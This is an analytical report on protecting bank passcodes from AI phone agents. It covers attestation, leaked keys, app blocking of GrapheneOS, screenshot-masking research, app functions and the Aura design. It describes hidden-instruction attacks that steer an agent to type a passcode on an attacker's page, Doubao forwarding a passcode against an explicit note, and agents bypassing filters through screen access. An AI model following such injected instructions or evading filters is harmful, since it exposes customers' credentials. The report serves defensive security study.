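| Snapshot feature | No, it is part of the approved system | Not on a PC, where Recall runs |
| Installed agent | No | Probably, on Android |
| Built-in agent | No | Unclear, and at most as a known app |
| Remote agent | Usually, on an emulator; not on a rented phone | Only if the operator's software holds the relevant permissions |
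| Camera | No | No |

Attestation helps most against the remote agent. The other protections work poorly against it because its operator controls the machine. But a container or an ordinary virtual phone has no genuine attestation key to sign with, so the bank's server can refuse the agent before any passcode appears.

An operator can avoid this by renting out real, unmodified phones. Google offers two signals that may help a bank spot them. One shows how many verdicts the bank's app has requested on a device in the past hour, and its highest level means more than 50. The other, still in testing, lets a bank leave a small mark on a device and find it again after a factory reset. Both work best on a phone that serves many customers and would reveal little about one that serves a single customer at a time.

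Play Integrity also protects only the app. If the bank shows the same passcode on its website, a remote agent can open the site in a rented browser, so the bank would need a separate check there, such as reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification.

No attestation signal detects a camera pointed at the screen. A phone operated by the robotic arm in *See-Control* could be a new, certified, fully updated model with nothing installed on it, and it would receive every label.

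### Leaked keys

Attestation depends on keys that should never leave a phone's protected hardware, but some have leaked. Anyone who has a leaked key can sign a false description of a phone.

In its design for the German wallet, the interior ministry (BMI) says that well-documented public methods use leaked keys to make a modified phone look like a locked one. Google publishes a list of revoked keys, but the ministry says Google doesn't update it often enough and that leaked keys regularly circulate before they appear on it. The ministry therefore plans to keep its own blocklist and to look for signs of tampering from inside the app, partly to defend against keys that have leaked privately.

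Most people using leaked keys have been owners of modified phones who wanted their apps to work again. Android Authority's *Google Play's latest security change may break many Android apps* (2025) explains that they used to pass Google's check more easily, by imitating a certified version of Android or getting Google to rely on software evidence. Google's move to hardware evidence blocked most of these methods. The article predicted that these owners would soon have to use leaked keys or restore their phone's original system.

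Google has made attestation keys leaked from newer phones less useful. Older phones leave the factory with their keys installed. Since Android 12, phones have been able to fetch short-lived certificates instead, with a different one for each app. Android 15 makes this compulsory. Each certificate also shows roughly how many the phone has received in the past 30 days, so a server can spot a phone that has requested far more than normal.

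A genuine phone may also supply the attestation for a different machine. The random number doesn't prevent this, because it proves only that the attestation is fresh. Google warns that a phone with just the basic label might be supplying attestations for a virtual one. Apple gives developers an approximate count of the keys it has certified on a device in the past 30 days, so that they can spot a device that serves many others. The BMI finds this count of limited use, since Apple doesn't define what a suspicious number is, and requesting it could let Apple track users.

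An installed agent with ordinary permissions can't do any of this by itself. Doing so requires either a leaked key and control of the phone's system, or a second phone and someone to run it. A company operating remote agents or a criminal could have both.

GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* recommends a stronger method called pinning. The bank records a key held in the customer's phone when the customer signs up, and later accepts only fresh attestations tied to that key. A key leaked from another phone then can't be used to impersonate the customer's phone. Pinning doesn't help if the customer's phone was already sending false attestations at sign-up.

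### Old phones pass and GrapheneOS fails

GrapheneOS's developers complain that Google's check accepts phones that have gone years without a security update but rejects their own system, which they consider much more secure. Google's current rules support most of this complaint.

The device label doesn't require recent updates on any version of Android. The strong label has required them since May 2025, but only on Android 13 and later. A phone running Android 12 can still earn the strong label without recent updates, although Google advises developers to check the Android version as well. The complaint therefore holds for the default label and for older versions of Android, but not for the strong label on Android 13 and later.

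GrapheneOS earns only the basic label because the other two require Google certification, which it doesn't have. But when GrapheneOS starts on a phone with a locked bootloader, the phone's hardware can still produce a signed certificate with the result "self-signed" and the fingerprint of GrapheneOS's key. A bank that used key attestation directly could compare that fingerprint with the ones GrapheneOS publishes for 21 Google Pixel models. GrapheneOS says it lists only devices that still get proper security updates.

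Google says that a certified device has passed hundreds of compatibility tests and shipped with Play Protect, its malware scanner. This gives a bank some reason to trust a new phone, but little reason to trust one that stopped receiving updates in 2019.

Google's estimates of the effect of its 2025 changes suggest why banks might accept old phones. Requiring an update within the past year reduced strong verdicts on Android 13 and later by about 14.5 per cent, while the stricter hardware rule reduced device verdicts by only about 0.4 per cent. A bank that insisted on recent updates could lose a noticeable share of its customers, but it would lose very few by refusing uncertified systems. This gives banks a commercial reason to accept old phones and refuse GrapheneOS, but not a security one.

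### Who gets refused

The best count of affected apps comes from a volunteer list, PrivSec's *Maintained Compatibility List for International Banking Apps*, which covers several hundred banking and identity apps that people have tested on GrapheneOS. By June 2026, about 40 of the apps from outside the United States appeared to have been crossed out. These include the British banks Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, and two national identity services, Denmark's MitID and Brazil's gov.br.

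The figure is only a rough guide, because some of the apps fail for reasons other than Play Integrity, and the list, which began as a record of compatible apps, may omit ones that never worked. The figure does show that most banks people have tested still accept GrapheneOS. Some officially support it, including the Swiss banking app Yuh. Several national identity apps also work, such as those of France and Austria.

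An app can block only part of a service. According to the list, the German bank N26 uses Play Integrity to block new sign-ups on GrapheneOS, while existing accounts continue to work. In the Netherlands, users report that ASN Bank's app still shows their accounts but, since October 2026, has sometimes blocked payments through Wero, a European payment system (*Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026)). The bank hasn't announced the change, so the evidence is limited to user reports and replies from support staff that users have posted.

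GrapheneOS has also accused Revolut of singling it out. Horne (2026), in *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut*, reports that some GrapheneOS users had trouble logging in that August, even though the app still supported Android 9, released in 2018. Google Wallet blocks GrapheneOS altogether. Keverenge (2026), in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*, reports that users in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America have other ways to pay by phone, but those in North America, about 35 per cent of the total, have few.

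Governments have made similar choices. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) reports that the Android app for the EU's Digital Identity Wallet enforces Play Integrity, and that users asked its developers in February 2025 to remove the requirement. The EU's age-verification app drew the same complaint that July. Germany plans to have its own wallet check for the strong label, which GrapheneOS can't earn. The EU is ordering Google to open Android to rival assistants, even though its own identity app relies on Google to approve the phone.

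The wiki also reports that in 2026 Volkswagen's app stopped letting GrapheneOS users control their cars. Volkswagen told one owner that the app depended on "certified Android standards".

People who have been refused access can do little except complain to the developer, use a website if there is one, or carry a second phone. Critics of trusted computing predicted this in 2003, though they feared it would happen on a much larger scale.

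### What the defenders can show

Google's main evidence is that apps using Play Integrity features see 80 per cent less unauthorized use, on average, than other apps. Companies that use the service include Uber, TikTok, Stripe and the Indian payment firm Paytm.

The number is hard to interpret. It compares apps that adopted the service with apps that didn't, and developers who adopt it may also take other precautions. Google doesn't define unauthorized use in its announcement, and the term could include cheating in a game or using a paid app without paying. One Google manager said the figure meant less fraud, cheating or data theft, but didn't give separate numbers for each. The figure doesn't measure how much bank fraud the check prevents or how it affects agents.

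Germany's identity wallet has to resist skilled attackers, but in practice phones don't come with a certificate showing that they can. The interior ministry (BMI) therefore wants to know each phone's model and patch level, so that it can look up known weaknesses and stop vulnerable phones from using the wallet's keys. Key attestation provides that information. The ministry is less sure about Google's verdict on a phone, because it can't see how Google's servers reach it.

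Wero's operator, the European Payments Initiative (EPI), gives a different reason for preferring Play Integrity. According to a reply that one user posted, EPI says key attestation can show that a key is in protected hardware but can't verify the app or the operating system. Android's documentation contradicts this, because the certificate it describes includes the start-up result, the system's key and the app's signing certificate. EPI would have a stronger argument if it said that Play Integrity also looks for signs of attack after start-up and takes less work for the bank. A bank that checks certificates itself has to add new GrapheneOS fingerprints as models come out, keep up with changes to Google's root certificates, and handle some cheap phones whose key attestation doesn't work.

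That work would let a bank accept a secure system that Google hasn't certified, but the bank could start with something easier. Google advises developers to collect verdicts for a while before enforcing them, and then to match the response to the risk, for example by asking for extra verification on a less trusted device. A bank could show the passcode as usual on a certified phone with no screen-reading app running, ask the customer to close any running agent, and let a GrapheneOS customer approve the payment with a separate card reader.

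## Does showing the agent less work better?

A capture-exclusion flag hides a bank's whole page, including the balance the customer may want an agent to read. Some researchers think an agent should instead get only what its task needs. Phone software could mask private items before a screenshot leaves the device, apps could offer agents named functions to call, or phone makers could rebuild the operating system around such exchanges.

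### The trouble with blanking a window

Zou and colleagues at Tsinghua University, who proposed Aura, call the flag "all-or-nothing". One of their screenshots shows the Doubao assistant reporting that it couldn't capture a protected page, which supports ByteDance's statement that the assistant obeys the flag. The assistant also refused to operate some banking and messaging apps, which the researchers say made it safer but less useful.

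The flag also doesn't protect private material on ordinary screens. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to send a beach photo to Bob. Its screenshots along the way may capture recent contacts, message previews and other photos. A gallery app can't sensibly protect every picture, because people use galleries to share them.

A developer has to set the flag without knowing what any later agent will be doing. The same photo may be the one thing an agent needs today and irrelevant to its task tomorrow, so it is best to decide what to show item by item, once the task is known. The strongest argument for showing the agent less is an argument for this kind of selection, which a setting that covers a whole window can't provide.

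### Masking the screenshot

CAPED, the system that Shen and colleagues built, works like this:

1. A small language model on the phone reads the owner's instruction and lists what the task needs, such as a photo of a certain person in the gallery app. It replaces names in the instruction with placeholders.
2. At each step, CAPED identifies the app on the screen and looks up how private that kind of app usually is.
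3. It divides the screenshot into pieces of text, icons and images, and masks the protected ones unless they match the task. For an image, a vision model checks whether it shows what the owner asked for.
4. It sends the masked screenshot and the reworded instruction to the remote agent.

The researchers tested CAPED on 28 tasks in apps where they had planted private facts. An AI judge then listed the planted facts it could still work out from the screenshots the agent had received, excluding any that the task required. The exposure score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to serious matters such as health. Raw screenshots scored 0.766 and masked ones 0.268. Replacing only names and similar text lowered the score only to 0.752, because it left photos and shopping recommendations in view.

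The agent did as well with masking as without it on these tasks. When the researchers removed the step of reading the instruction, leakage fell to 0.028, but the agent completed only 9 of the 28 tasks.

The results were weaker outside the purpose-built apps. In Gmail, Drive and Photos, leakage fell only from 0.433 to 0.347. On AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks, the agent completed 77 (66.4 per cent) without CAPED and 64 (55.2 per cent) with it. The researchers attributed seven of the 19 new failures to CAPED. Usually, the altered picture had led the agent to take a different path or run out of steps. CAPED had seldom covered something the agent needed.

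The 11-point drop may understate how much masking hurts the agent's performance. CAPED leaves everything visible in apps it doesn't recognise, and the AndroidWorld run included many such screens. A stricter filter would mask more of them and probably cause more failures.

### When the filter gets it wrong

*GUIGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much steeper loss, even with a strong commercial model, Gemini 3 Pro, planning the agent's actions. An open model, Qwen3-VL, looked for private items in each screenshot, and the system blacked them out before sending the screenshot to Gemini. The tasks came from MobileWorld, another benchmark for phone agents.

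| What the system tried to black out | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.6% |
| High-risk items | 41.6% |
| High- and medium-risk items | 7.5% |
| All risky items | 3.3% |
| All risky items except those the task needed | 8.1% |

Masking the medium-risk items as well raised the share of information masked by only 8.9 percentage points, from 3.0 to 11.9 per cent, but it made most of the remaining tasks fail. The method in the last row is the closest to CAPED's, and it did little better than masking everything. Wang and colleagues mainly blame the filter, which missed some private items and covered harmless ones that the agent needed.

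Results on GUIGuard-Bench, a benchmark of 13,830 screenshots from 630 agent sessions, support this. The best models could nearly always tell that a screenshot contained something private, but they typically found only 50 to 70 per cent of the private items. When a model also had to label each item's risk, category and relevance to the task correctly, the best score was 13.3 per cent on Android and 1.4 per cent on PCs. That standard is harsh for a filter that masks every private item, which only has to locate them, but a filter that lets agents see what their tasks need must also judge relevance.

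The masks themselves work well. In a later version of the study, people marked the private items and the researchers blacked them out. Two AI models then tried to recover the hidden items and failed on 93.4 and 98.1 per cent of them. The researchers attributed the successful recoveries mainly to text that people had forgotten to mark.

CAPED and GUIGuard used different agents, filters and tasks, so their losses of 11 and 47 points aren't directly comparable. But in both, agents did worse in ordinary use. This drop had not appeared in GUIGuard's step-by-step tests, where Gemini's plans on masked screenshots stayed close to its original ones, scoring about 3.4 out of 4 for consistency, but in a live task small errors add up over many steps.

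Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MaskClaw*, built a filter that chooses whether to allow a screenshot, mask parts of it, or stop and ask the owner. They tested it on 832 screens rebuilt from common app layouts with made-up data. Each screen came with a task and one of three invented users, including a health worker and an office worker, because the right choice depends on who is sharing what with whom.

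MaskClaw chose correctly 71.7 per cent of the time, against 55.7 per cent for a program that only looked for patterns such as phone numbers. It failed to mask 19.6 per cent of the screens it should have masked. The researchers call this the leak rate, though it includes cases where MaskClaw asked the owner, who could still have said no. More worryingly, it recognised only 37.7 per cent of the screens where it should have asked the owner.

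A cloud model given the same background information, by contrast, asked almost every time and was right on only 16.6 per cent of the screens. It also had to receive the unmasked screenshot before deciding. Zhao and colleagues scored single decisions and didn't measure how many tasks an agent could finish with MaskClaw in place.

### The passcode, masked

Suppose a customer asks a remote agent to pay a bill, and the bank's app displays a six-digit passcode during the payment. With the flag, the bank decides that the code is private, whereas masking hides the code only if it matches the filter's rules.

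CAPED would protect this passcode poorly, because its rules hide images on financial pages but leave text visible. It replaces names and similar details with placeholders, but might not catch a bare number. If it didn't recognise the bank's app, it would show the agent the whole page. CAPED would better protect a code sent by text message, because it masks text in messaging apps unless the task needs that text. The bank's flag would protect the passcode better than the texted code, because it can't cover the messaging app.

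The owner could correct such rules over time. MaskClaw turns a user's cancellations and edits into new rules, which it first checks in a test environment. In the researchers' scenario about large money transfers, an agent using the learned rules followed the user's corrections 76 per cent of the time. That rate would be a clear improvement for message previews, but it's too low for a passcode, because one mistake may be enough to expose it.

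Filtering is harder when the task needs the code, because uncovering it gives the remote model exactly what the bank wanted to keep from it. CAPED can ask the owner before uncovering a masked item, but this feature has had no real trial. It came up only a few times in the tests, and the software approved the requests automatically.

*PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) describes a better approach, in which software replaces each private value with a label and keeps the real value on the device. The remote model would see something like "number 1" in place of the passcode and reply with an instruction to type number 1 into a certain box. The device would then type the real digits. This works well for a passcode because the model only needs to know where the code goes.

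The labels also have to stay consistent when a value changes form, for example when one page shows a full address and the next shows only the street. PrivacyGuard links such versions. In two comparisons on Android tasks that depended on these labels, it completed 17 of 30 and 20 of 30, while a method that recognised only exact repeats completed 8 and 7. It also cut leakage by 34 to 83 per cent compared with the closest earlier system.

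But PrivacyGuard lets the agent decide where a value should go. If a hidden instruction sends the agent to an attacker's page, the agent can tell the device to type value number 1 there, and the device will enter the real passcode even though the remote model never sees it.

### Functions instead of pictures

Zou and colleagues regard masking as a patch, because the agent still works from pictures, which are hard to check and control. If an app offers its services as functions, the agent needs no pictures. A bank could offer a function that pays a named bill and returns only the word "paid". The customer could approve the payment with a key in the phone's protected hardware, so no passcode would appear.

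Google is building this into Android under the name AppFunctions. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* explains that an app can publish functions that agents on the phone can find and run. Developers can also offer them from their own servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. An agent can then work with the service without using the phone's screen.

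Functions would protect a bank's data more reliably than masking, because the bank decides in advance what each function returns and no software has to guess which parts of a page are private. But developers have to write the functions, and an agent can do only what they have thought of and are willing to allow. A shop could accept orders from agents but offer no function for comparing prices. This again lets developers veto what agents do, which is a good reason for the European Commission's order to let rival assistants press an app's buttons too.

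Google tells developers that they are "fully in control" when an assistant uses functions they have written. With Computer Control, a preinstalled assistant works through the app's ordinary interface, and Google says the assistant is in control. Google presents these as separate options, and its description doesn't suggest that writing functions stops an assistant from using Computer Control. A bank could offer a carefully written function for paying bills and still have an assistant reading its pages.

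### Aura

Aura would remove that second route. Its system agent interprets the owner's request and makes a plan, but it can't operate other companies' apps. Each app has its own agent, which runs in isolation and receives only the details it needs for its part of the plan. A protected component called the Agent Kernel checks every message between the agents.

The kernel relies on a registry that gives each agent a signed identity card. The card lists everything the agent may ever request and the internet addresses it may contact. If a calculator requests the owner's contacts, the kernel denies the request. An agent that books tickets has no access to notifications, so it can't read a private message that arrives while it is working. The kernel also marks information from websites and other apps as untrusted, and asks the owner before an agent uses it in a sensitive operation such as a payment.

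Zou and colleagues compared Aura with two versions of the Doubao assistant on 80 tasks, 35 routine and 45 risky, from MobileSafetyBench, a set of safety tests for phone agents.

| | Doubao Standard | Doubao Pro | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks completed | 26 of 35 | 27 of 35 | 33 of 35 |
| Risky tasks where the agent did the harmful thing | 19 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| Average time per task | about 441 seconds | about 513 seconds | about 69 seconds |

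The paper gives Doubao's failure rate on risky tasks as about 40 per cent in the abstract but more than 50 per cent in the introduction. The counts in the table come to 42.2 and 40.0 per cent, so the abstract is right.

The comparison favours Aura in ways unrelated to its security. Doubao had to navigate real apps, whose screens load slowly and change while it is processing them. Aura ran on a simulated phone, where its agents called interfaces that the researchers had made for the test. The systems also used different AI models. The speed and completion figures therefore show what phones might gain if every app provided interfaces for agents, which some large app companies have commercial reasons not to do.

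The safety figures mostly measure the agent's judgement. Ten of the risky tasks contained hidden instructions, and both versions of Doubao resisted all ten. They did much worse when the request itself was harmful, for example when a user asked for a comment endorsing a hateful post. The standard version failed 7 of the 13 tasks involving private information, and the other version failed 5.

One of the researchers' cases resembles the bank's problem. A user asked the assistant to forward a memo that contained a seminar passcode and a note saying not to include the passcode in the message. Doubao forwarded the passcode anyway. Aura stopped the message because an AI model in the kernel compared it with the note and found a conflict. The model had to see both the passcode and the note to do this, so Aura kept the passcode from the recipient but still exposed it to at least one AI model. The same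 kind of check also blocked one of the harmless tasks.

Zou and colleagues warn that, because the system agent sees less, it might approve a reasonable request, such as posting a comment, without knowing what the app's agent will write. They ask developers to make their apps' agents refuse harmful requests, so Aura's safety depends partly on how well each developer does this.

### What the new designs still need

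A filter has to read everything to decide what to hide. CAPED, PrivacyGuard and MaskClaw all assume that the filter and the place where it runs are trustworthy. In CAPED and PrivacyGuard, the filter is meant to run on the owner's device. MaskClaw also allows it to run on an employer's private server, and an employee may not want that server to read personal messages.

CAPED hasn't yet run on a phone. In tests on a separate computer, its filter added about 2.3 seconds to each step of the agent's work. If phones can't run the filter fast enough, companies will be tempted to move it to their own servers, which would then receive the unmasked screenshots.

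An enclave could protect the filter from other software, and attestation could show the owner or the bank that the filter was unaltered. Aura already depends on both. It also needs someone to run its registry, and Zou and colleagues suggest makers of phones and operating systems, along with other interested parties. That would put Google in much the same position that worries critics of the Commission's certification scheme.

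An agent can bypass the filter if it has another way to see the screen, as an installed agent with screen-recording or accessibility permission does. Yuan and Li exclude this kind of bypass from PrivacyGuard's threat model, and Shen and colleagues exclude malicious apps and compromised operating systems from theirs. Functions have the same weakness, because an agent that finds no suitable function can open the app and read the screen.

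| Observer | Does masking keep the passcode from it? | Do functions that never display the passcode? |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot feature | Only if its pictures pass through the filter | Yes, there is nothing to save |
| Installed agent | Only if it has no screen access of its own | Yes, unless it opens the app instead |
| Built-in agent | Only if the phone's maker gives it masked pictures | Yes, unless it opens the app instead |
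| Remote agent | No, its operator controls any filter | Yes, unless it signs in as the customer |
| Camera | No | Yes, there is nothing to photograph |

To stop an agent on the phone from opening the app and reading it, the bank would still need the capture-exclusion flag, along with Android's setting that reserves text for accessibility tools. But the flag also blanks the screen image for a filter, unless the operating system exempts the filter. Masking can therefore work alongside the flag only if the filter is part of the phone's own software. The owner couldn't choose another company's filter without the phone maker's help, which is close to Apple's proposal that outside assistants work through its own agent.

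The flag also remains better when a developer already knows what is secret. A bank knows where its passcode will appear and doesn't need an AI model to find it. Masking is more useful in galleries, inboxes and shopping apps, where the private items change with every task and an occasional mistake is easier to tolerate.

The bank would still need attestation for the remote agent, because the agent's operator can ignore the bank's functions and open the app with the customer's password.
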